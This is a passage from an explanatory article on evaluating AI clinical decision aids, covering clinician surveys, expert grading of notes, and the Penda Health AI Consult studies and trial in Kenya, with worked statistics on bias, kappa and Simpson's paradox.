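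| All detractors | 13 | 3 | 13 | 0.0 |

Corga da Silva and colleagues published every row except the second. In their abstract, they report 44.8 as the result under "conservative" assumptions and leave out the zero. To get 44.8, they counted all 13 people who dropped out as passives, which assumes that none of them had turned against the tool. The score falls by 3.4 points for each of the 13 who would have been a detractor instead, so five detractors would bring it down to 27.6.

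It is unlikely that all 13 were detractors, because their daily ratings for help with decisions averaged 4.12, close to the 4.19 from those who finished. The true score is probably well above zero, but it can't be determined from the pilot data. The published confidence interval, from 62.5 to 100, accounts only for chance variation among the 16 who answered, not for who is missing.

The daily ratings have the same weakness. Twenty-seven people filled in the form on the first day, and 20, 17, 14 and 12 on the next four. Over the five days, the average rating for help with decisions rose from 4.07 to 4.25, and the spread of the answers roughly halved. On the fourth day, the published average and spread for time saved are possible only if all 14 people gave a 4 or a 5. People may have come to like the tool more, or those who didn't like it may have stopped filling in the form. The researchers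 tested for a trend and found none, but they could include only the ten people who had answered on all five days.

### Whom to ask, and when

Asking only the people who use a tool leaves out those who gave up on it. A large example comes from Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, which built an aid called AI Consult into its electronic records. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) studied a version in which clinicians pressed a button to get advice and could then rate it thumbs up or thumbs down. Clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of the ratings were thumbs up.

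These nearly unanimous positive ratings come from fewer than one visit in ten. Over the eight months of the study, clinicians pressed the button at only 21.7% of 258,106 visits, and they rated only some of the responses. They chose both when to ask for advice and whether to rate it, and someone who finds a response useless may close it without rating it and call the next patient.

Obong'o and colleagues chose their interviewees more carefully. Researchers from PATH, a global health organisation, picked eight of the 16 clinics to include some where staff used the tool often and some where they rarely did. They then chose staff there at random and approached them individually. This reaches people whom a call for volunteers would miss.

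Ratings may also depend on seniority. In the DR. INFO pilot, the four medical students rated the tool's help with decisions 4.75 on average, the 12 attending physicians 3.94, and the one head of service 2.40. These groups are tiny, and the overall relation with years of practice fell just short of significance. If it is real, junior clinicians may either gain more from advice or miss more of its errors. Evaluators should at least report the groups separately, because otherwise a survey with more students could make the same tool look better.

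Clinicians surveyed straight after a visit remember details that they will have forgotten by the end of the month, but they are rating the advice before they know the laboratory results or whether the patient recovered. Clinicians surveyed at the end of a study can take those outcomes into account, though the least interested may have dropped out by then. It makes sense to ask at both points, and to ask those who drop out one short question about why they stopped. A five-day trial, such as the DR. INFO pilot, is too short to show whether enthusiasm outlasts the novelty.

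### Who is asking, and whether they know the name

People tend to favour whatever they think the interviewer favours. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured this bias in *Yours is Better!*. In Bangalore, India, an interviewer showed 200 men the same short music video on two identical phones and told them that one phone used her new video player. The video on that phone was preferred by 103 men, while 41 preferred the other and 56 thought they looked the same. The bias was largest when a foreign interviewer with a translator questioned auto rickshaw drivers, of whom 35 chose her video and 7 chose the other.

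The researchers then made one video plainly worse, with less than a fifth of the resolution in each direction and half the frames per second. Four of 50 drivers preferred the worse one when the interviewer claimed neither video, compared with 27 of 50 when the foreign interviewer claimed it as hers.

A clinician who has used an aid for weeks has much more experience to judge it by than a driver who has watched two clips at the roadside. University students, who are closer to clinicians in education, mostly resisted the pressure to be polite, but the number who preferred the bad video still rose from one in 50 to ten in 50. Clinicians may also have more reason to be polite than the drivers did, if the person asking is their employer or secured the funding for the tool.

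In the DR. INFO pilot, all the researchers worked for the company that makes the tool, and five of them had co-founded it. Participants put their names on their daily ratings, so a physician who had a low opinion of the product had to tell its makers under their own name. The researchers left four anonymous entries out of the analysis of individuals. The makers of a tool often evaluate it themselves. For example, *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support*, a Grand Challenges grant announcement, describes a plan for the same team to build a tool for chronic diseases in Kiambu County, Kenya, and survey its users.

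Anonymity makes criticism safer, but if answers are fully anonymous, nobody can match them to the clinicians' decisions or find out who has stopped answering. Assigning each clinician a code number solves most of this, provided that someone outside both the company and the clinic's management holds the list of names. The interviewer should also have no stake in the tool and should avoid presenting it as an improvement.

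### The tool in general, or one piece of advice

Clinicians who are asked "Is this tool useful?" tend to average over weeks of use, and the memorable cases will weigh most. A question about one patient is easier to answer accurately. More importantly, an evaluator can compare the answer with what happened to that patient's plan.

The daily question about decisions in the DR. INFO pilot falls between the two. It referred to "today" and listed information seeking, retrieval, diagnosis, treatment and management as examples of improved decisions, so a physician who had only looked up a dose faster could fairly agree that their decisions had improved. Some use had little to do with patients, as participants ticked "individual study" in 31 of the 90 entries and "exam preparation" in 16.

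Questions about what the clinician did are better still. Dell and colleagues cite research on patient surveys in Indonesia that suggested asking about events and behaviour instead of opinions, because people held back criticism. An evaluator of a decision aid could ask clinicians which test or drug they changed after reading the advice, and which recommendation they rejected and why. Clinicians can still be wrong about whether the change was an improvement, but the evaluator can look up whether it happened.

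Such questions also show when a clinician likes an aid because it agrees with them. Corga da Silva and colleagues cite an evaluation of another tool, OpenEvidence, in which physicians' satisfaction averaged 3.60 out of 4 although the tool mostly reinforced plans they had already made. Reassurance has some value when a physician's plan is right but does harm when the plan is wrong, and the satisfaction score may be the same in both cases.

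The form should also make criticism as easy as praise, unlike the one in Kano, which asked for a written description only from workers who reported an error. One remedy is to ask every respondent to name a fault. None of the 16 people who finished the DR. INFO pilot were detractors, but when the researchers asked what they had liked least, eight said the tool was slow, six said its answers were too general or superficial, and four said it had trouble understanding their questions.

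Even a well-worded scale stops being informative when nearly everyone picks the top answer. Because of this ceiling effect, a better version of the tool can't score higher, and a slightly worse one may not score lower. In *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, 20 patients filled in the System Usability Scale, and their answers clustered at the most favourable end. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the answers to different statements rise and fall together, was only 0.44 because the answers hardly differed. Researchers usually want at least 0.7.

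Responses reached a similar ceiling in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a later study of AI Consult. All the clinicians with the tool said it had improved care, 75% of them substantially. A scale with more points may help a little. Asking clinicians to rank recommendations from best to worst helps more, because they can't put all of them at the top.

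The layout of a rating scale can also cause mistaken answers. Davis's original scale ran, unusually, from "likely" on the left to "unlikely" on the right. In *Comparison of Four TAM Item Formats*, IBM employees rated an office program on several questionnaires at once. Among those given the Davis statements with this scale, 7.3% gave answers that clearly contradicted their other ratings, compared with 0.4% of those whose scale rose from left to right.

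### Something to compare the answers with

A rating of 4.16 out of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing how the clinician would have rated the alternative. Nearly all the DR. INFO participants already used reference tools such as UpToDate at least several times a week. The pilot had no comparison group, so its ratings can't show whether the AI added anything to those tools.

Clinicians without a decision aid can't rate it, but they can answer questions that make sense with or without one, such as how sure they are of the diagnosis or how rushed the visit felt. An evaluator can also give this comparison group a different aid, such as a searchable copy of the national guidelines, and ask both groups the same questions.

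Another way is to have the same clinicians judge the same cases with and without the tool. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, two forensic specialists reviewed 60 case descriptions unaided and later reviewed them again with a language model's recommendation. They rated the tool's usability and their trust in it before they learned what a medical board had recommended, so the board's answers could not influence their ratings. Because the unaided review always came first, practice could explain some of the difference between the two reviews.

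Without a comparison, clinicians can easily credit a tool with changes that have other causes. One clinician at Penda told interviewers that patients' net promoter scores for the clinics had noticeably improved with AI Consult. The published monthly scores from February to September 2024 were 73, 72, 76, 78, 70, 80, 77 and 78. They rose slightly overall, with a low in June, while use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits. These figures cannot separate any effect of the tool from the effects of other changes at the clinics that year.

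### What clinicians can report best

Clinicians are the best available source of information about their own working day. They know when a tool is slow, when it interrupts them and why they didn't open it, none of which an evaluator can learn from laboratory results alone.

Obong'o and colleagues interviewed or held group discussions with 42 staff, including 26 clinical officers. Twenty staff said that AI Consult complemented their own thinking on diagnosis, history-taking and treatment, and eight valued it for learning. The most useful finding, which an average of thumbs-up ratings could not have shown, was that clinicians mostly asked for advice when a case seemed difficult and skipped it when the case looked familiar. The researchers concluded that clinicians won't use an on-request tool when they are overconfident. Those may be the visits where advice is most needed, since a clinician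 who is confident but wrong won't ask for it.

Early users had already commented that the responses were too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a version of no more than a paragraph, which made up 61% of all requests during the study. In September, Penda added a button that graded the clinician's documentation, but clinicians hardly used it.

Kamau, Mbugua and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility, acceptance, and workflow integration of an AI-enabled clinical decision support system*, surveyed 29 clinicians and interviewed 11 people about a language-model aid in Kiambu for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The survey suggested that staff were ready for it, since 86% reported moderate or good computer skills and 69% already knew of AI in healthcare. But the interviews showed that the main obstacle was one that more training in AI would not have fixed. The clinics still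 kept paper records, so staff had to enter the same information twice while patients queued. A questionnaire therefore needs open questions or interviews beside it, because a fixed list covers only the problems its designers have thought of.

Surveys can also detect alert fatigue, in which clinicians receive so many warnings that they start to dismiss them unread. For *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support*, Sittig, Krall and colleagues (2006) sent an anonymous questionnaire to 225 primary care physicians at Kaiser Permanente in the north-western United States. The physicians used an older, rule-based system. The 110 who replied closely resembled the whole group in age, sex and years of service, though their opinions may have differed.

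Physicians rated the system fairly well. The statement that it helped them take better care of patients averaged about 3.5 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), even though they did not explicitly follow most of its suggestions. But 61% wanted fewer alerts, and 80% were less likely to accept one when they were behind schedule, and most of them often were behind. They also named the alerts they would switch off, including some drug interaction warnings that were false alarms because the patient's medicine list was out of date.

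Partly because of the survey, Kaiser Permanente's managers switched off all the preventive care reminders, revised the rules behind them and brought them back several weeks later. They were right not to remove the reminders permanently. In the earlier studies that Sittig and colleagues cite, physicians overrode between 54% and 91% of suggestions, and almost all the alerts they overrode were medically sound. The physicians could say which alerts annoyed them, but someone had to check patients' records to find out which alerts could be removed safely.

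## Having experts grade the notes, and what two Kenyan studies found

Evaluators who want more than clinicians' opinions of an AI decision aid usually have reviewers grade a sample of past patient notes. They then compare the grades of clinicians who had the aid with those of clinicians who didn't. Researchers have done this in two large studies of AI Consult, the aid at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. In both studies, reviewers gave better grades to clinicians who had the aid, but the researchers found no clear improvement in patients' health.

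### How a grading study works

The evaluator first chooses which visits to grade. For the earlier Penda study, Korom and colleagues drew 5,666 visits at random, so the grades reflect the clinics' ordinary work, unlike the grades for the 59 hand-picked cases in Kano.

Graders should not know which notes come from clinicians who had the aid. Korom and colleagues told their graders only that the visits had taken place in Kenyan primary care and what the clinics could offer. These graders had not heard of the aid or the study, so they had no reason to look for signs of the aid in the notes.

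They also need a scale on which each number means the same to everyone. Korom and colleagues defined every point from 1 to 5. For treatment, a 5 meant the right drugs and referrals plus written advice or a follow-up plan. The same care without written advice earned a 4. A plan with a somewhat inappropriate drug, such as an unnecessarily broad antibiotic, got a 2, and any antibiotic without an indication in the documented findings got a 1. The researchers counted a 1 or a 2 as an error.

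On the scale for tests, missing a potentially helpful test earned a 2 or a 1, while ordering unjustified tests earned a 3 at worst. A clinician who ordered every test on the list for every patient would therefore never be marked as making a testing error, and an aid could lower the error rate just by prompting clinicians to order more tests.

Before grading began, three physicians agreed on an example for each point of each scale. The graders studied these examples, attended training by video and could bring questions to regular sessions. Two of them then graded the same visit independently in 1,387 cases, about a quarter of the sample, which allowed the researchers to calculate agreement beyond chance:

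Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The physicians' agreement on whether a visit contained an error, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests. They found treatment errors in roughly half of the visits, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about 50% of the time. A kappa of 0.22 means the physicians agreed about 61% of the time, since (0.61 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.22.

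Agreement this low is not unusual when doctors review records. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites one meta-analysis with an average kappa of 0.31 and a later review with values from 0.32 to 0.70. According to *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training*, there is no accepted standard for agreement. Researchers often consider 0.7 good, but peer reviews often fall below that, the paper reports.

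With a kappa of 0.22, one grader's verdict on one visit is very unreliable. A comparison of thousands of visits can still be informative, because random disagreement affects both groups alike and tends to make a real difference look smaller. Mistakes that the graders share are a greater danger. If they all take a longer note for better care, adding visits and graders will make the result more precise without correcting that error.

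### The 2025 study

The clinicians in the earlier study used a new version of AI Consult that no longer required them to press a button for advice. Each time a clinician finished part of the record, OpenAI's GPT-4o model checked it in the background and returned a colour: green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician could open or ignore, and red for a warning the clinician had to acknowledge before going on.

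Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits from January 30 to April 18, 2025. OpenAI funded it, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who graded the visits, 29 of them from Kenya.

The main results come from March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the aid. The error rates in this table follow from the published reductions and the researchers' estimate of how many errors the aid would prevent each year.

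| What the physicians graded | Visits with an error, without the aid | With the aid | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7 to 18) |

By these figures, the aid prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits. The results changed little when the researchers adjusted for clinic, clinician and patient, except that the reduction in testing errors was no longer statistically significant.

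The graders also ticked the specific faults they saw. The largest changes were in what clinicians wrote down. The share of notes lacking relevant examination findings fell from 45% to 34%, and the share lacking key details of the history fell from 69% to 59%. Clinicians' decisions changed less. Inappropriate drugs fell from 59% to 52% of visits and wrong main diagnoses from 27% to 23%. Missing drugs, wrong doses and overlooked additional diagnoses hardly changed. Unjustified tests rose from 14% to 16%, which could be chance, and they would not have counted as errors on the scale.

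The clinicians' opinion of the aid was better still. Of the 57 clinicians who had it, 36 answered the survey. All 36 said it had improved their care, and the net promoter score was 78, but only 42% were very satisfied and the rest were somewhat satisfied. Korom and colleagues also asked clinicians with and without the aid whether the electronic record system improved their care. Those with the aid answered more favourably, though the difference was only just significant and fewer than half of those without it replied.

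Eight days after each visit, Penda's staff tried to phone the patient. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the aid group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of the follow-up data were missing, so even a significant difference would have been hard to trust. The rates of unplanned returns to Penda were also similar, at 6.0% and 6.2%.

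Whether patients sought care elsewhere after the visit was a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. Patients given a drug the graders judged inappropriate were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those given only appropriate drugs (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients' decisions depended on whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If so, a decision aid that leads a clinician to withhold a useless antibiotic could increase the share of patients who seek care elsewhere.

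Staff also filed 12 safety reports, seven about patients in the aid group and five about the others, with one death in each group. The reviewers found no case in which the aid's advice caused the harm.

### The randomised trial

A stronger study followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics from April 22 to July 16, 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for AI Consult.

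Six Kenyan family physicians with 10 to 16 years of experience reviewed 2,000 visits. They did not know which clinicians had used the aid, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. They rated how strongly they agreed that the diagnosis and treatment plan were appropriate and that the note was comprehensive. With the aid, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as great for the diagnosis, 1.68 times for the note and 1.71 times for the plan, and no 95% interval went below 1.24. If half the plans scored above a given rating without the aid, an odds ratio of 1.7 would raise that share to about 63%.

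Research assistants telephoned patients three and 14 days after the visit to measure their health, without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event, such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two panel members judged each reported event independently. The researchers lost track of fewer than 1% of the patients, whereas the earlier study was missing about 60% of its data.

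Treatment failed slightly more often with the aid (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77, in favour of the aid, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

This kind of reversal, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, can occur when the two groups are spread unevenly across places with different risks. Suppose there are two clinics. The first treats sicker patients, and by chance most of its clinicians have the aid.

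| Invented clinic | Failures without the aid | Failures with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Both together | 35 of 2,000 (1.8%) | 49 of 2,000 (2.5%) |

Patients do better with the aid in each clinic, but they do worse in the combined figures because the aid group contains three times as many of the sicker patients. An adjusted analysis removes this distortion by comparing patients within each clinic and then combining the comparisons.

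The groups in the trial were uneven in this way. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the aid and 401 saw one without it. At Kawangware, the numbers were 329 and 24, and at Pipeline they were 90 and 585. The statistician had randomly assigned the officers in small blocks, apparently without a separate draw for each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues did not publish failure rates by clinic and group, so readers can't confirm that more officers had the aid at the clinics with more failures. Differences between individual officers may also have contributed.

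The adjusted figure is the better estimate because patients at different clinics are not easily compared. But it depends on a statistical model that has to separate the effect of the aid from the effects of 16 clinics and 103 officers, using only 196 failures. The model's estimates favoured the aid at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because models of this kind pull each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

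The same trial can sound like a small failure or a substantial success, depending on which figure is reported. The University of Birmingham's announcement gives the raw treatment failure rates, 2.2% with the aid and 2.0% without it. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That number comes from the adjusted odds ratio (1 − 0.77 = 0.23), although more patients in the aid group had failed treatment. The researchers express the adjusted result more clearly, as about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

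### Diagnoses and prescriptions for five conditions

If the graders were right that clinicians with the aid chose better diagnoses and treatments, the improvement should also be visible in individual decisions. The researchers had chosen several conditions in advance to check this. PATH, the trial's sponsor, describes them in *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) as common but often untreated or misdiagnosed, so an aid had much room to improve care.

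| Condition | What the researchers counted | Without the aid | With the aid | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever of 38°C or more | Antibiotics given or withheld correctly | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Malaria | Malaria drug despite a negative test or no test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
| High blood pressure | New diagnosis | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
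| High blood pressure | Treatment started after a new diagnosis | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Type 2 diabetes | Patient classed as at risk | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |
| Type 2 diabetes | At-risk patient tested | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) | 0.84 (0.56 to 1.26) |
| Malnutrition in young children | Diagnosed | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
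| Malnutrition in young children | Referred to a nutritionist | 35 of 120 (29%) | 44 of 130 (34%) | 1.14 (0.61 to 2.13) |

None of these rows shows a clear improvement. The malaria result tells us almost nothing, because only 59 patients received a malaria drug and the interval runs from one sixth of the odds to more than three times the odds. The samples for fever and malnutrition are also too small to rule out a useful effect.

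For high blood pressure, by contrast, the analysis included more than 5,500 adults, and the upper end of the interval for the odds ratio is 1.08, so the aid is unlikely to have raised the odds of a new diagnosis by more than about 8%. In Abaluck and colleagues' study in Kano, the aid's advice on blood pressure seemed to be the main reason that academic reviewers gave better ratings than on-site physicians did, but at Penda the aid did not lead clinicians to diagnose more high blood pressure.

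The only significant result was that clinicians with the aid classed fewer patients as at risk of diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the aid may have recognised some of these people as already having diabetes, which would move them out of the at-risk group. The published counts of diagnosed patients were nearly equal, at 32 with the aid and 33 without, which doesn't support this explanation, though the counts may leave out people diagnosed earlier. In both groups, more than nine in ten at-risk patients got no diabetes test.

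The clearest sign that clinicians changed what they prescribed is that antibiotics cost less with the aid. They averaged $3.71 per patient with it and $3.85 without it, and the adjusted difference was 15 cents, with an interval from 4 to 25 cents. The language model cost 4 cents per patient, not counting the cost of building the aid into the record system and supporting its users. Feverish patients got antibiotics about as often in both groups (76% and 79%), so clinicians may have chosen cheaper ones. This result is more convincing evidence of a changed decision than a grade, because a drug's price does not depend on how well anyone writes. However, the researchers thought of the comparison after the trial and looked at several kinds of drugs, and a cheaper antibiotic may or may not suit the patient better.

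### Why grades can rise when decisions do not improve

Graders judge a clinician's decisions from that clinician's own description of the visit. Suppose two clinical officers see the same inflamed throat with pus on the tonsils and prescribe the same antibiotic. One writes "sore throat, amoxicillin". The other has an aid that prompts for examination findings, and adds the pus, the fever and the absence of a cough. On the scale that Korom and colleagues used, the first prescription may be a serious error because nothing in the note justifies an antibiotic, while the second looks appropriate. The graders would credit the aid with one fewer treatment error, even though both patients received the same treatment.

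Clinicians often leave things out of their notes. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits at clinics for American veterans with the notes from those visits. Most of the notes omitted some part of the visit, and only 31 accurately reflected the problems the patient had raised. An aid that prompts clinicians to record more of what they already do will therefore improve the grades their notes receive, even if it teaches them nothing.

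A note can also describe care that the patient didn't get. In the trial, clinicians could copy parts of the aid's suggestions into the record. If a note says the officer told the mother which danger signs to watch for, a grader can't know whether that conversation happened. *Electronic Health Records as an Educational Tool* makes the related point that trainees' SOAP notes can be complete and still contain no clinical reasoning.

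By the end of the 2025 study at Penda, the typical note had about 600 characters with the aid and 490 without it. Clinicians also had a reason to write notes that would clear the aid's warnings, because in March Penda's managers began telling each clinician how often they had finished a visit with a red warning unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues. A clinician can clear some red warnings by changing the treatment and others by adding a sentence to the note. In February, before this coaching began, treatment errors were 4% lower with the aid, a difference that could be chance. Afterwards they were 13% lower. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching with getting clinicians to act on good advice, which is plausible, but coaching in how to clear warnings would produce the same pattern.

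The aid also tended to flag the notes that the graders faulted. The graders found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. This is evidence that the warnings reflect real problems, as Korom and colleagues argue, but the graders and the aid worked from the same text, so both would miss whatever the clinician had left out. For tests, the colour was unrelated to the graders' opinion.

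This doesn't prove that the better grades came from writing alone. Visits lasted about three minutes longer with the aid in the 2025 study, and some of that time may have gone into examining the patient. In published examples, clinicians deleted a needless antibiotic after a warning and added an overlooked diagnosis of anaemia in a child. Deleting the antibiotic changed the patient's care. But we can't tell from the grades whether the seven-point fall in inappropriate drugs came mostly from such changes or mostly from better justifications for the same drugs.

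### How the trial's researchers explain the gap

Agweyu and colleagues read the grades as strong evidence of better care, and argue that it may improve patients' health later. Fourteen days is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure, for instance. They had also planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller effect. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

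Alastair Denniston, a co-author, adds in the University of Birmingham's announcement that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment, so better reasoning may barely change their outcomes. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less to improve. Officers with and without the aid also worked in the same buildings and could discuss their cases.

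The researchers do not mention another probable overlap. The earlier study ended four days before the trial began and took place at nearly all the same clinics, so some officers in the comparison group had presumably been using the aid the week before. Korom and colleagues found signs that clinicians learned from it. By the end of their study, the share of visits in which the aid's first response included a red warning had fallen from 45% to 35% in the aid group but stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. If the officers kept what they had learned, the trial would understate the aid's effect.

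These arguments are good reasons not to conclude that the aid has no effect on health. Some rare benefits would also not show up in an average. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow message about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, and she heard a murmur that led to a diagnosis of a heart defect. She also said she finds the advice helpful about half the time, which is more useful to know than the survey's unanimous approval.

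But the argument that outcomes are slow and rare applies only to health, because clinicians make diagnoses and order tests on the day of the visit. Small samples can explain the lack of improvement for fever, malaria and malnutrition, but they hardly explain it for high blood pressure. Poor advice is not an obvious explanation either, since the panel rated 92% of a sample of the aid's red-warning advice as safe and appropriate.

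### Letting AI models do the grading

An AI model can grade every visit for a small fraction of what physicians cost. Korom and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same grading instructions as the physicians. On most measures, the models' grades matched the physicians' grades more often than the physicians' grades matched each other. For treatment errors, kappa was 0.35 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians and 0.22 between two physicians. The exception was tests, where GPT-4.1's grades matched a physician's slightly less often than a second physician's did.

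This result does not show that the model is better than physicians at recognising good care. Each physician's grades vary somewhat at random, and when two physicians are compared, both sets of variation lower their agreement. A model that applies the instructions consistently adds little variation of its own, so it can agree with each physician more than they agree with each other. A model that consistently preferred longer notes would also benefit from this if physicians preferred them too.

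The models' ratings also showed larger reductions in errors with the aid. Treatment errors fell by 22% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19% in o3's, compared with 13% in the physicians'. For history-taking, the reduction was 46% in both models' ratings and 32% in the physicians'. Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a possible cause, meaning that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes to get favorable feedback from one OpenAI model, and two other OpenAI models then graded the notes.

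Later studies have tested AI graders on written answers to medical questions. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese set of test questions, two physicians agreed on 76% of judgements about whether an answer met a given criterion, a kappa of 0.51. Narrow questions like these seem to produce better agreement than a general rating of a visit. Every AI grader there was stricter than the standard the physicians had settled on. On a smaller set of English cases, the AI graders agreed with physicians less well (about 0.67, where 1 is perfect) than the physicians agreed with each other (about 0.73).

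Strict grading does little harm to a comparison if it applies equally to both groups, but favoring one group's style would do much more harm. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that strong models came close to the agreement of individual physicians, but showed bias and rarely declined to grade. A grader of clinical notes should decline often, because many notes don't contain enough information to judge the decision.

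An evaluator who uses an AI grader should therefore choose one from a different developer than the aid's. The evaluator should also check, on a sample of notes graded by both the AI and physicians, that the AI finds the same difference between the two groups of clinicians as the physicians do. Checking only how often the AI agrees with physicians is not enough.

### How to get more out of grading

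Some ways to improve expert grading are routine. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, researchers recruited 67 experienced doctors to review deaths in English hospitals. The doctors received a day of training, written guidance and a structured form, and worked only at hospitals with which they had no connection. They could ask for missing laboratory reports, and they consulted an expert about every death that seemed avoidable. Under *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a set of reporting guidelines from 2026, researchers should describe such checks, including any monitoring of the reviewers and feedback to them.

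A study needs more than one expert to grade its notes, because the result can depend on who does the grading. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice*, two blinded reviewers rated notes from before and after practices began using AI to write them. The first reviewer's average rating for overall quality rose from 4.00 to 4.63 out of 5, while the second's fell from 4.58 to 4.44.

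The gain from adding graders follows a standard formula, in which r is the reliability of one grader and k is the number of graders whose scores the evaluator averages:

Reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If we use the kappa of 0.22 for treatment errors as r, two graders give a reliability of 0.36, and it takes about eight to reach 0.7. Using eight graders might be worthwhile for a decision about one clinician. For comparing two groups of clinicians, it is usually better to have the graders read more visits, with some graded twice to measure agreement.

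The evaluator should also spread harsh and lenient graders evenly across the groups being compared. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, a plan for reviewing 4,000 emergency admissions from two periods, assigns each of 80 reviewers three randomly chosen records from every hospital: one from the first period, one from the second, and one that another reviewer also reads. A harsh reviewer then lowers the scores of both periods equally. The same method works for comparing visits with and without an aid.

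None of these steps corrects for a fuller note. The simplest way to do so is to grade the decisions separately from the prose. An assistant can reduce each visit to a fixed list of complaint, measurements, test results, diagnosis, tests ordered and drugs prescribed, so that every case has the same format. This removes some details that might have justified a decision, but it does so for both groups. The scale should also penalise unnecessary tests as heavily as missing ones.

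An evaluator can measure how the writing affects grades by taking 100 notes and adding accurate but unimportant detail to each, without changing the diagnosis, tests or drugs. Each grader then gets the short version of some notes and the long version of others. If the long versions get higher marks for treatment, the graders are partly rewarding the writing, and the size of the gap shows how much of the aid's apparent benefit could come from the writing.

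It also helps to keep the draft that the clinician wrote before seeing the advice, so that graders can tell whether the clinician then added a drug or only more text. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier version of AI Consult and found that in 62% of visits the clinician had not changed the note after seeing the advice.

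For a small sample, the evaluator can record the visits with the patients' consent, as the researchers did at the American veterans' clinics. A grader who hears the consultation can tell whether the officer asked about the cough or only wrote that there was none. But a recording still leaves the diagnosis uncertain. If the officer treats a fever as malaria, the grader can't tell from the recording whether the patient had parasites in their blood.

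## Checking tests and treatments against laboratory results

A rapid malaria test can show whether a patient has malaria from a drop of blood. But in ordinary care, the result exists only if a clinician thought of malaria and ordered the test, so patients whose malaria nobody suspected do not appear in the laboratory's records. Test allocation means which patients get a test, judged against who has the condition. To measure it, an evaluator has to test people whom the clinician did not choose to test.

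### Why the clinician's own orders are not enough

Estimating a test's accuracy from selected patients can cause a large error. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates this with an invented screening programme in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if they are typical of everyone with the same scan result, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan detects only 57% of cancers.

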